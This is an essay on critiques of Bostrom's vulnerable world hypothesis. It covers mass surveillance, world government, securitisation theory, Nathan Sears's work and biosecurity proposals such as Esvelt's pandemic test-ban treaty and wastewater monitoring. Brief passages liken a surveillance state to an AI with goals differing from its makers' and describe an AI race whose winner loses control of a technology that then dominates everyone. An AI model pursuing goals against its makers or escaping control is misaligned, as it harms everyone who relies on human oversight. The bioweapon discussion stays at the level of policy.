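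He also doubted the common belief that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that one person working alone could kill no more people in 2012 than 2,000 years earlier, and a finding by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's. Sandberg had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

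This weakens any claim that a Type-1 vulnerability is visibly approaching. It is less damaging to the hypothesis itself, since the easy-nukes scenario involves a sudden break, and a flat trend up to 1933 would not have helped Szilard predict whether a nuclear bomb could be made with glass and batteries. A commenter under Hanson's post also noted that measuring by cost is flawed because someone who steals a bomb does not pay what it cost to build.

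Piper's Vox article reported another of Hanson's worries, that strong global governance could become a single point of failure and reduce competition between political systems. Bostrom names both drawbacks in the journal version and adds that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. He can reply that his argument needs a world authority only for the gravest dangers, so countries could still compete over everything else. But an institution strong enough to disarm every state could also expand its own powers, and no rival would be left to stop it.

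### Who would the system stop?

Piper also questioned Bostrom's optimism about how universal surveillance would affect ordinary policing. Better information would not stop the police from enforcing laws selectively, and it would make bad laws more effective. If a government criminalizes legitimate conduct, a system that detects nearly all crime will catch nearly everyone who engages in it.

Bostrom's best answer is the narrow purpose he gives the system. Almost nobody thinks people should be free to destroy cities, and a system confined to preventing that would leave unpopular opinions and unusual lives alone. But he defends the cost of the Panopticon by citing its "utility for regular law enforcement", the wider use that would make it a net saving. These two defences conflict. A system that ignores everything except preparations for mass destruction protects people from selective enforcement,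 but it would prevent little ordinary crime and so lose most of the savings meant to offset its cost.

One of Bostrom's footnotes suggests letting citizens, rather than officials, decide which suspicious clips reach the authorities. The software could send a clip, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive it, with identities restored, only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. This low threshold gives a lot of power to a prejudiced minority. Suppose only 10 percent of the population would vote to investigate some harmless behaviour, such as an unfamiliar form of prayer. A panel of 100 would still include at least ten such people about 55 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the population felt that way, the clip would go to the authorities more than 99 percent of the time. A higher threshold would protect minorities better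 but let more real plotters through.

### Are states the greater danger?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* sets aside privacy and freedom as reasons to oppose the Panopticon because their loss is obvious. It argues instead that a global surveillance state would probably increase catastrophic risk.

The essayist argues from history that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 percent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the essayist estimates that the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of their own country's. Neither reaches the threshold, as the essayist acknowledges, but much of the killing happened inside a state's own borders, where a world government would do nothing to prevent it.

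The essayist then compares a surveillance state to a powerful AI system whose goals might differ from those of its makers. A government has to stay in power to achieve its official purpose, whatever that is, so it has a reason to find and destroy dissent. At least 15 percent of humanity might well resent a regime this strict, and killing them all would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

The historical record is less decisive than it looks. Only states have killed on this scale, but only states had the means, so the record cannot show what individuals would do with easy nukes. On the other hand, past tyrannies had foreign enemies and competitors, which a world government would not have. A commenter replied to the second argument that intense surveillance might be needed only during a dangerous period, and that a well-designed authority would not treat its own survival as the goal.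 Emergency institutions do sometimes close when the emergency ends, but few of them have been able to monitor everyone who wanted them closed.

In a footnote, Bostrom had considered regimes that kill their own people, treating them as a special case of Type-2a. He imagines an AI police force that can crush any resistance while robots replace the workers, so that mass murder would no longer cause a revolt or ruin the economy. He takes some comfort that the same technology would give rulers less reason to kill, because they could keep power without killing and could easily afford to support everyone. This reasoning is reassuring about rulers who kill from self-interest, but ideology can also be a motive, as it was for the Khmer Rouge.

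The same essay proposes finding an antidote for each black ball instead of relying on surveillance. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might deal with engineered diseases, and people might survive easy nukes by living further apart. In Amara's transcript of his TED talk, Bostrom similarly suggests that the urn may also contain "golden balls" that protect against black ones. The essayist argues that if every black ball has an antidote, people should draw many balls at once, because the danger and its cure may then come out together.

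Drawing many balls at once, however, improves the chance of survival only slightly. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and the black ball is fatal unless the antidote comes out before it or at the same time. Drawing one ball at a time gives a 50 percent chance of survival. Drawing ten at a time raises it to about 55 percent, because the two balls come out together only one time in eleven. With ten black balls and one antidote for each, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.1 percent when drawing one at a time and 0.2 percent when drawing ten at a time.

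More antidotes improve the odds far more than speed does. If each of the ten black balls had nine separate antidotes, any one of which was enough, the chance of survival would be about 35 percent even if people drew one ball at a time. The essayist expects antidotes to be plentiful because white balls have vastly outnumbered black ones so far. But even if most inventions are useful, it doesn't follow that any of them stops a particular weapon.

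A commenter objected, more practically, that a discovery protects nobody until people have produced and distributed it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach almost everyone. The essayist answered that only a technology cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon should count as an antidote, which preserves the model by making antidotes rarer.

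The two sides really differ over whether a black ball makes mass surveillance necessary. The first commenter argued that ordinary defences have by definition failed against a black ball, so something like mass surveillance is needed to prevent its use. The essayist replied that this made the need for surveillance true by definition. Bostrom's terms partly support both. A Type-1 vulnerability makes devastation extremely likely under present institutions, but it closes as soon as an affordable defence exists. Surveillance might therefore be needed only from the weapon's appearance until such a defence exists, and nobody can say in advance whether that would take two years or never happen.

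### Emergency powers and consent

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp extended the criticism from one paper to the whole field of existential risk studies. They argued that researchers must account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent existential risk, and that the field's most influential approach reflects the values of a small, unrepresentative group. They wanted more democratic ways of deciding which risks matter and what to do about them.

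Applied to Bostrom, the objection concerns who should supply the quantities his argument leaves out. Estimating the chance of a black ball requires technical knowledge. Deciding how much freedom to give up for a given reduction in risk does not, and philosophers and security officials have no special authority to decide it. Bostrom could accept this, since he leaves the final weighing to others. The objection is harder to reconcile with his view that global governance could be effective without being fully legitimate.

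Timing also makes consent difficult. Bostrom expects the public to support severe measures after several cities have been destroyed, when people are least likely to judge them calmly. Before an attack, voters have little reason to agree. Another critic on the EA Forum described surveillance as a collective action problem, in which each person accepts a large and certain loss for a small reduction in a risk that may not arise in their lifetime.

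### Does the case depend on longtermism?

Torres had earlier examined who would press a doomsday button, and by 2021 had become a severe critic of Bostrom. In *Against Longtermism*, also published by Aeon, Torres listed the idea of a global surveillance system among the reasons to regard longtermism as dangerous. Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. Torres argued that if trillions of future lives are at stake, almost any sacrifice by people alive today can seem justified.

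The worry about longtermism is fair for some uses of the argument, but the version in Bostrom's journal paper does not depend on longtermism. His threshold is well below extinction, and the deaths of more than a billion living people would be a catastrophe on any moral view. Longtermism matters when someone believes the hypothesis is very improbable and still wants the Panopticon, because a tiny probability can support drastic measures only if the loss is multiplied by an enormous future population.

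Even that calculation does not clearly favour surveillance. A permanent global tyranny could ruin the same future, so counting trillions of lives raises the stakes on both sides. A longtermist still has to ask whether a black ball or a captured world government is more likely to ruin it.

### Testing the premises

The critic who described the problem of consent also reconstructed the case for surveillance as an argument with four premises, while noting that Bostrom would not commit to it. The premises are that the knowledge needed to cause a global catastrophe is available, that the physical means are available, that somebody wants to use them, and that surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk. The hypothesis could establish at most the first three, because the fourth requires a separate comparison of surveillance with every other policy.

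The critic objected less to the third premise than to the conclusions usually drawn from it. People who threaten mass destruction to get something might negotiate, so surveillance is not the only way to stop them. People who want destruction for its own sake will not negotiate, but they are fewer and probably less competent. As for the fourth premise, governments could restrict materials, limit publication, or let only carefully screened people do dangerous work. Another commenter thought that doing all of this might come close to universal surveillance.

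The critic then imagined surveillance under ideal conditions, with good people running an effective, worldwide system that everyone had agreed to democratically, and argued that it would still do some harm. Drawing on the legal scholar Neil Richards, the critic argued that people develop unusual ideas in private and become more conventional when watched. Trust might also lose some of its value if nobody had to earn it. Several commenters thought these harms were small compared with the destruction of humanity, and one thought that people who grew up with the system would mind it no more than the British mind security cameras. The critic largely conceded this and saw the main danger in what happens when the ideal conditions fail.

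A mass surveillance system could fail in several ways. If it covers only some countries, attackers can work in the others. If it is less effective than people believe, governments may neglect vaccines and other defences. If it is effective, people who want to do great harm have a new reason to seek jobs inside it. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, even random hiring would place two or three members of the apocalyptic residual among the 2.6 million officers in the earlier calculation, and such people would be more likely than others to apply.

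### Building limits into the system

Bostrom's main proposal for preventing abuse is "structured transparency", a system that would work only with permission from several independent parties and would show each official only the information that person legitimately needed. He thinks clever cryptography and institutional design might produce surveillance that is very effective at its official task and "somewhat resistant" to other uses, a claim he later repeated with van der Merwe without the word "somewhat".

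Cryptographers can already divide a key so that a chosen number of holders must cooperate to use it. Choosing that number involves a tradeoff. Suppose there are five holders, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, in an emergency, a 10 percent chance of being unreachable.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that corrupt holders can unlock the system | Chance that it can be unlocked in an emergency |
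|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five looks like a good compromise, but its low risk of abuse depends almost entirely on the holders being independent. If one government appoints or can threaten all five, the chance that three are corrupt may be nearly as high as the chance that one is. A global system would need holders whom no single power could pressure, and they would be hard to find under a dominant superpower of the kind Bostrom finds theoretically satisfactory.

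Other methods limit what the watchers learn. To find out which phones were near all three robberies in a series, the police would normally collect every number that each phone mast had recorded, most of which belong to innocent people. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford developed a way to find the numbers common to several lists while the lists stay encrypted.

The method scrambles each phone number twice, and the order doesn't affect the result. One party turns each phone number into a large number *h* and raises it to a secret power *a*, and another raises the result to a secret power *b*. Since (*hᵃ*)ᵇ equals (*hᵇ*)ᵃ, a phone that appears on two lists produces the same doubly scrambled value on both, so the parties can spot the match without reading the other entries. They do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime, so the scrambling is practically impossible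 to undo without the secret powers. If a city has a million phones and each mast recorded a random 10,000, only about one phone would be on all three lists by coincidence. The police would learn one or two numbers instead of about 30,000.

Nielsen calls a more ambitious version of this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". People under surveillance would have strong assurances that the system served its agreed purpose, based on more than the word of those in charge. In the phone example, such an assurance can prove that the police see only the matching numbers, but not that the robberies took place or that a court was right to allow the search.

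These methods also work best when the watchers know exactly what they are looking for. Checking a list of phone numbers gives a clear match or no match. The High-tech Panopticon would have to recognize from video that somebody is preparing to use a weapon, possibly one invented the previous week, and any rule vague enough to catch an unfamiliar weapon would leave the operators a lot of discretion. Bostrom also warns, in his last footnote on the subject, that even a system that worked perfectly and was never abused might inspire other governments to build their own without the democratic safeguards.

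## What did security scholars make of it?

Any government that built such a system would probably call it a security measure. International relations scholars have a theory about what happens when somebody calls something a security matter, and two of them have applied it to Bostrom's hypothesis.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

In the 1990s Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other members of the "Copenhagen School" developed securitisation theory, which starts from the observation that people deal with an issue differently once they regard it as a matter of security. A speaker with some authority tells an audience that something they value will not survive unless they accept exceptional measures. If the audience agrees, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and officials may do things they would not otherwise be allowed to do. Scholars call the thing to be protected the "referent object",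 which during the Cold War was usually the state.

Bostrom's easy-nukes story has all of these elements. Szilard and Einstein are the speakers, the United States is the object, the cheap bomb is the threat, and closing university physics departments is the exceptional measure. The audience is the difficult element because, Bostrom writes, the government could not publicly explain the ban in any detail, as the explanation would itself be dangerous. So voters and courts would have to accept emergency powers without hearing the case for them.

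Securitisation theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat and how that changes their politics. It doesn't address whether the threat is real, so it can't show that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. But if the theory is right, even a true warning can lead to bad government.

### Existential security

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, thought humanity needed more of this kind of security thinking. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a framework for threats of human origin that could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. *Global Policy* published the article the year after it published Bostrom's.

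Sears argues that these threats belong under "security" because security means protecting something from threats to its survival. But he thinks the two existing frameworks, national and human security, have serious limitations here. National security protects the state, and applying it to a threat that all states share could make the threat worse, since each state may arm against the others to protect itself. Human security protects individual people, while Sears's alternative protects humankind as a whole.

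A machine-generated abstract of Sears's article lists his means of protection as comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience. It also lists states and global political institutions as the main actors, and a timeframe of generations.

| | What it protects | Main dangers | Means of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | The state | Other states | Military force and the balance of power |
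| Human security | Individual people | Poverty, disease, repression and violence | Development, aid and legal protection |
| Sears's existential security | Humankind | Human-made threats to civilization or the species | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience |
| Bostrom's general measures | Civilization | Technologies that nobody has invented yet | Near-perfect preventive policing and strong global governance |

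Sears shares Bostrom's belief that humanity has become able to destroy itself. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) traces this starting point to Bostrom's 2013 article on existential risk and Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, both separate from the vulnerable world hypothesis. Sears's framework doesn't need an urn, because nuclear weapons and climate change already exist, and he doesn't mention surveillance or world government in his abstract. Mutual restraint suggests several powers that limit one another, whereas Bostrom's argument would also allow a single power that nobody can limit.

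Another of Sears's papers comes much closer to the hypothesis. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the EA Forum, reproduces its abstract. In it, Sears asks why nobody has found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, although it seems likely to exist. He suggests that civilizations become able to destroy themselves before they develop the political structures to prevent it. He calls this the "anarchy-technology dilemma" and attributes it to technology growing faster than political control.

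Suppose that political control is now twice as strong as it needs to be, but that it grows by 1 percent a year while the need for it grows by 3 percent. The margin would disappear after about 35 years. A reform that doubled political control overnight would add only another 35 years, because the need would still be growing faster. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has a unit for measuring either quantity. Bostrom is more hopeful. He thinks institutions can catch up for good, because sufficiently strong policing and global governance would make it safe to go on developing technology.

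The silence of the sky is weak evidence for Sears's dilemma because it has many other possible explanations. Intelligent life may be rare or too far away to detect, for example. The dilemma is still valuable as a clear statement of the same worry by someone trained in international relations. Sears saw the lack of world government as the central problem and paid much less attention to murderous individuals.

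### Hobson and Corry's critique

Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35. That September, Global Policy published a memorial section on his work. In their introduction, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) wrote that his 2020 article was still the most cited in the journal's series for early-career researchers. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) described Sears's project as an attempt to reimagine international relations "almost from the ground up".

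Tom Hobson, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Olaf Corry, of the University of Leeds, used their contribution to ask whether that project was wise. Only four sentences of their article cite Bostrom's 2019 paper. Hobson and Corry criticize the policy layer and the thinking behind it, but don't discuss the urn or assess whether the hypothesis is true.

They first argue that existential risk researchers in general have treated risks as plain facts and security as good and attainable, without asking how the word "security" affects politics. They think this is largely because the field grew out of rationalist traditions and had little contact with sociology or critical research on security. They call the vulnerable world hypothesis "the most dramatic indication to date" of where this uncritical attitude may lead, namely to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive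 "micro-policing".

The charge that Bostrom is "uncritical" is only partly fair. He acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism, quotes a critic of surveillance at length and refuses to judge the overall balance. Hobson and Corry go too far when they describe him as "advocating for the urgency" of extensive exceptional measures. But his criticism is mostly about the effects of surveillance, such as conformity and abuse. He says much less about who would declare the emergency, or what would happen to science if governments began to treat invention as a security problem.

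Their second objection, which they credit to Cremer and Kemp's earlier criticism of Bostrom, is that he treats risks as if they were threats. They use "threat" to mean a direct, looming danger, such as an army massing at a border, and "risk" to mean a condition that makes some future harm possible. Exceptional measures against an army can end when the army withdraws. It is hard to say when a government should end exceptional measures against the mere possibility of harm, because that possibility never quite goes away.

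This objection fits Bostrom's text well. He wants the capacity for intense surveillance in place before anyone knows which technology it will be needed for, and he writes that humanity will remain vulnerable until both governance gaps are gone. He says that a particular vulnerability closes when people develop an affordable defence. A government could then lift its measures against that one technology, but another vulnerability might open the following week, so a general system would have no end date.

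Still, the distinction between risk and threat doesn't settle what a government should do about dangers that arrive without warning. A new pathogen might never be a looming threat in Hobson and Corry's sense, because the first sign of it could be the outbreak. The distinction is also a much weaker objection to the partial measures. Background checks in laboratories and better tracking of materials are ordinary risk management, like fire regulations, and governments can adopt them without suspending normal politics.

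Hobson and Corry next question the idea of "humanity" as the thing existential security would protect. They point out that people have long disagreed about who counts as human or civilized, and have excluded some groups as "savages". Even when everyone is included, talking of one humanity can hide that some people produce most of the danger and others are most exposed to it.

Bostrom's definitions give some support to this worry. A black ball destroys the civilization that invents it, so the European ships that ruined other peoples do not qualify. His economic measure of devastation, a fall of more than half in world GDP, also gives rich countries far more weight. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15 percent of the world's people, but if its whole economy disappeared for a generation, world GDP at market exchange rates would fall by only about 2 percent. Losing the economies of the United States,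 China and the European Union would reduce it by about 60 percent. Bostrom also has a measure based on deaths, which counts everyone equally, and he includes any event "at least as bad" as his two benchmarks, so the African collapse could still qualify on other grounds.

The next objection is mainly to Sears, who wrote that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. Hobson and Corry doubt this. Wæver built his theory as a simplified model of how states talked about security in the post-war period, and he wanted to warn scholars against extending the word to poverty or the environment without considering its "us-and-them" logic. Hobson and Corry fear that anyone who applies the model to the whole planet will carry over its focus on the state, and so assume a world state without admitting it. Bostrom, at least, openly discusses strong global governance and a single dominant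 power.

Hobson and Corry's last objection is about who would define humanity's interests and choose the means of protecting them. They draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, for whom the sovereign is whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. They expect these decisions to fall to "a global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies. Powerful countries could then pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

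The best evidence for this objection is Bostrom's remark that one dominant superpower would in theory be enough, if it could act "unilaterally" in a "sufficiently dire emergency". He doesn't say who would judge whether an emergency was dire enough, but a state that can act unilaterally doesn't need anyone else's agreement. He limits policing to acts that a very large majority condemns, but adds "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" in brackets, which would give powerful groups a larger say than their numbers alone would. Ćirković's defence that the measures are proportionate to the threat doesn't answer the objection, because somebody still has to judge whether they are proportionate.

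One of Bostrom's footnotes contains a similar objection. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, objected to "the power of a few designated 'experts' to declare some topics off-limits". Bostrom cites this to explain why somebody might leak a dangerous discovery. The case also shows that people may resist a security elite by publishing what it wants to keep secret.

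Hobson and Corry ask whether existential security will bring necessary collective measures or wear away normal politics, but they leave the question open and do not propose a better way to decide. In the same memorial section, Bernstein's *Existential security and the governance challenge* (2023) discusses what its subtitle calls "the antinomies of securitisation". An antinomy is a conflict between two principles that both seem sound. Hobson and Corry's question is an example, because declaring an emergency may be the only way to make states act, but it may also free them from the rules that make their actions tolerable.

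### Why appeals to humanity tend to lose

Sears's later work suggests that an attempt to declare a world emergency on behalf of humanity is likely to fail. In his doctoral dissertation on "macrosecuritisation", or securitisation on a scale larger than the state, he examined why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to everyone.

He answers that the great powers hear two competing stories, one in which humanity is in danger and states must act together, and another in which the nation is in danger from its rivals and must stay ahead of them. No world body has the authority to speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. When the national story prevails, they fear each other more than they fear the common threat.

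According to Sears, three things affect which story wins: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the people who raise the alarm have at home, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He examined three cases: the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

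The atomic case shows how the second influence can work. Bostrom notes that most Manhattan Project scientists favoured proposals such as the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear energy under international control, but had little power over the decision by then. The case also suggests that disaster may not bring states together. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 was not enough to produce international control the following year, though Bostrom may be right that the loss of a few cities would win support for severe policing at home.

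The dissertation's three cases are a small sample, and one of them isn't over. Their outcomes also differed. States did agree to ban biological weapons, although the convention has no system for verifying compliance. The dissertation is therefore better evidence about how cooperation fails than about how often it does.

The consequences for Bostrom's hypothesis differ across his types of vulnerability. In another paper, Sears assessed whether eight leading states could threaten humanity's survival through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence, and found that only China, Russia and the United States could. Agreement among these three might be most of what the world needs to prevent a danger like the safe first strike, but that kind of danger also gives them the most reason to distrust one another. A deal between three governments would not be enough to deal with a pathogen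 that anybody could make, because every country would have to police its own laboratories.

Sears's findings reduce the chance that Bostrom's second general measure, strong global governance, is available, but they don't make the hypothesis less likely to be true. If states can't build such governance, the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition, and any black ball humanity draws will be more dangerous.

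*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to explain why states find it so hard to give up dangerous technologies. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum summary by the same author, President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control of atomic energy, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, countries had organised their defences around the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes too entrenched to remove easily before people agree that it is dangerous.

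According to the summary, nuclear weapons may also make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse. If deterrence has a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year, a leader faces a risk of only about 2 percent over a four-year term, and may reasonably decide that other problems are more urgent. But the risk over 200 years is about 63 percent, and each generation of leaders can make the same choice for the same reason until war comes. Cold War and more recent surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, but most didn't list it among their country's biggest problems.

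This supports Bostrom's doubt that states would cooperate in time once a danger became visible. But the Collingridge dilemma is also a problem for his plan to prepare early, when nobody knows what the black ball will be.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the threat of nuclear war already puts humanity in an emergency, and that the liberal international order has prioritised maintaining the nuclear order. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025), a conference paper about the war in Ukraine and relations between NATO and Russia, he describes two opposing appeals to survival. Governments say that the state needs nuclear weapons to survive, while advocates of disarmament say that these weapons could end the human species. Lewis-Jones thinks the second appeal can succeed only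 if it overwhelms the first. He thinks a plan for global nuclear control has only marginal prospects while the great powers are competing, but wants scholars to pay it more attention.

### Anarchy at the top and at the bottom

Sears and his successors mostly use "anarchy" as their field does, to mean the lack of an authority above states, which need not involve chaos. Realists such as Kenneth Waltz argue that states under anarchy must look after their own survival, because nobody else will. Other scholars think states can learn to trust each other without a world government, as Finland and Sweden do in Bostrom's example.

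Bostrom says in a footnote that his semi-anarchic default condition is a different concept, meant to be relatively neutral between these schools. It applies to individuals as well as states, and it includes the range of human motives, which the usual definition of anarchy does not. A world with a government that could not stop a lone attacker would no longer be anarchic in the usual sense, but it would still be semi-anarchic in Bostrom's. The reverse is also possible. If every country policed its citizens perfectly but none trusted the others, the world would be safe from easy nukes but exposed to a first strike.

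The anarchy Bostrom describes is a matter of degree, so the world could leave the default condition gradually, through stronger treaties and inspections. Hobson and Corry are doubtful because the world consists of many unequal societies, and anyone who claims to speak for all of them does so from a particular position within it. More governing capacity would not remove that problem, and might only help one society impose its view of the common interest.

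More recent writing on international relations discusses the step from anarchy to a single dominant power, often citing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), for example, cites it in discussing how governments turn commercial AI into a security issue. The paper argues that warnings about abstract threats meet little resistance when people have no direct experience that contradicts them. By that reasoning, a black ball should be easy to securitise, since nobody has ever seen one. But Sears's cases suggest that people who are persuaded of a danger may still conclude that their own country should get the technology first.

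Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2024 article by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh on controlling superintelligent machines through "republican constitutionalism", the tradition of dividing power so that no one can hold all of it. Hobson and Corry cite Deudney's 2018 article on the "planetary geopolitics" of a global machine civilization. Deudney's work covers similar subjects to Bostrom's, but neither citation is evidence that he took up the vulnerable world hypothesis.

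Rendall and his colleagues are more useful for testing Bostrom's remark about a dominant superpower. They argue that a race for such an advantage has three dangers: a rival may win it, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of the technology, which would then dominate everyone, including its makers. In his remark, Bostrom describes the world after one state has become dominant but leaves out how it got there. Such a race is one of his Type-2a vulnerabilities, so a state that raced for dominance would first expose the world to one of the dangers its dominance was meant to remove.

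## How has biosecurity used the argument?

Biology is Bostrom's leading real candidate for a black ball. The first example in his abstract is do-it-yourself tools that would let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions. In his policy summary, he writes that one discovery in a field such as synthetic biology could suddenly put mass destruction within everyone's reach. Specialists in preventing engineered pandemics share much of this worry but seem to cite the hypothesis rarely. Their main proposals aim to stop infections rather than watch people.

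### One release or many bombs

Bostrom bases his case for biology on a comparison of two scenarios, "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom". In the first, a five-person team builds a single bulky bomb, and in the second, a team of the same size makes a pathogen that kills billions.

The table shows how much it matters that one release of the pathogen is enough, assuming that each team succeeds or fails independently.

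| Teams that try | Chance that each succeeds | Bombs expected | Chance of at least one bio-doom release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 5% |

A safeguard that stops nine teams in ten removes 90 percent of the expected bombs but lowers the chance of a biological disaster only from near certainty to 40 percent. A second safeguard that makes success ten times less likely brings that chance down to 5 percent. Several imperfect safeguards together can therefore greatly reduce the risk, at least for a while. If ten new teams tried every year, the 5 percent chance would grow to about 63 percent over 20 years.

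Bostrom proposes safeguards of this kind as partial measures for biology, including laboratory background checks, customer checks and a few monitored DNA suppliers. He also suggests licensing amateur biologists and limiting access to some advanced instruments and information. He gives no evidence that five semi-skilled people could ever make a pathogen like the one in his example.

### Esvelt's version of the problem

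Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more specific case in December 2021, when he told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that pandemics were a largely unappreciated problem for national security and nonproliferation. His testimony, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), was about research that tries to find the next pandemic virus before it spreads to people. The following year the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that the Swiss government supports, published his fuller argument.

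In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to assemble some viruses. They did not know of a virus likely to start a new pandemic, because nobody had publicly identified a credible one. He feared that well-meaning researchers would identify one and publish their finding. If they did, he expected that within about a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to kill millions single-handedly.

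This resembles a Type-1 vulnerability, including the people Esvelt calls "zealots", whom no punishment deters. It also removes a protection that Kallenborn and Ackerman found in the present world, which is that an attacker usually needs collaborators. But the number of capable people is still small compared with the population Bostrom had in mind. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, a random group of 30,000 would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one such person.

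Esvelt answers that skilled attackers would not be a random sample. Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist, joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme in 1990. Esvelt expects that a modern equivalent of Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor who sent bombs to bring down industrial society, would seek training in virology. These cases show that skill and murderous intent can occur together, but they are too few to show how often.

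Esvelt nevertheless offers a figure. He considers a 1 percent annual chance that somebody would deliberately release a publicly identified pandemic virus "quite conservative", and uses it to argue that identifying such viruses would kill about a hundred people for each one it saved. The reasoning is as follows:

- Nature contains over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century. Any particular virus therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time.
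- At 1 percent a year, the same virus would cause about one deliberate pandemic per century once somebody had identified it.
- One expected deliberate pandemic is at least a hundred times the natural risk that identification could have prevented.

The comparison assumes that both kinds of pandemic kill the same number of people and that defences do not improve much over the century. It also depends heavily on the 1 percent annual chance of release. If that chance were 0.01 percent, the expected harm and benefit would be about equal.

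Others doubt that terrorists would choose advanced biology. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* (2021) discusses the objection that known bioterrorists have used simpler methods. It replies that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones when skills and equipment are spreading, but accepts that some people may have reasons to overstate the risk.

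### Leaving a ball in the urn

Esvelt's first remedy is to prevent the dangerous knowledge from appearing. He proposes a "pandemic test-ban treaty", modelled on the ban on nuclear tests, to forbid the small group of experiments that could show that a virus could cause a pandemic. He argues that science would lose almost nothing because these experiments contribute little to vaccines or treatments.

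The treaty would mainly aim to stop reputable scientists from doing the experiments and publishing the results, so it would not need to catch every secret laboratory. If a rogue state announced such a virus, others would doubt the claim until someone independent confirmed it, because the state could have faked its data. The treaty would be much less demanding than Bostrom's requirement that no state or person escape control, but it would do little about an attacker able to do the research alone.

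Esvelt faced a milder form of Szilard's dilemma. In 2013 he thought of a way to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to spread an engineered trait through a whole wild species, a technique called gene drive. It might help eliminate malaria, but somebody could also use it to damage an ecosystem. He told nobody until he was confident that the technology favoured defence. Gene drives take many generations to spread, leave an obvious genetic signature, and can be overwritten by another gene drive. He and his colleagues reported their first laboratory results only after showing that overwriting worked.

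Esvelt draws a general rule from this. A discoverer can publish a technology that favours defence. If a countermeasure looks possible but does not exist, the discoverer should develop it privately before saying anything. If no countermeasure is in sight, the best option is to keep quiet and promote safer research with the same benefits, so that others have less reason to rediscover the danger. The rule gives someone in Szilard's position options beyond secrecy alone, though the last one only delays rediscovery.

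### Watching germs instead of people

Esvelt's other remedies are for when delay fails, as he assumes it eventually will. To detect an outbreak early, he would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater at airports and look for fragments that are rapidly becoming more common. Anything that causes a pandemic has to spread, so the method could reveal a pathogen nobody had seen before. He estimates that covering all 328 official ports of entry to the United States would cost less than $1 billion a year.

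Wastewater monitoring is a form of surveillance, but testing sewage from a whole airport shows what is spreading, not who is infected. The High-tech Panopticon is meant to catch a person preparing an attack, whereas wastewater monitoring detects an attack that has already begun. Monitoring would be useless against easy nukes, which destroy a city at once, but it can help against a pandemic because most of the eventual victims are still uninfected when the first signs appear.

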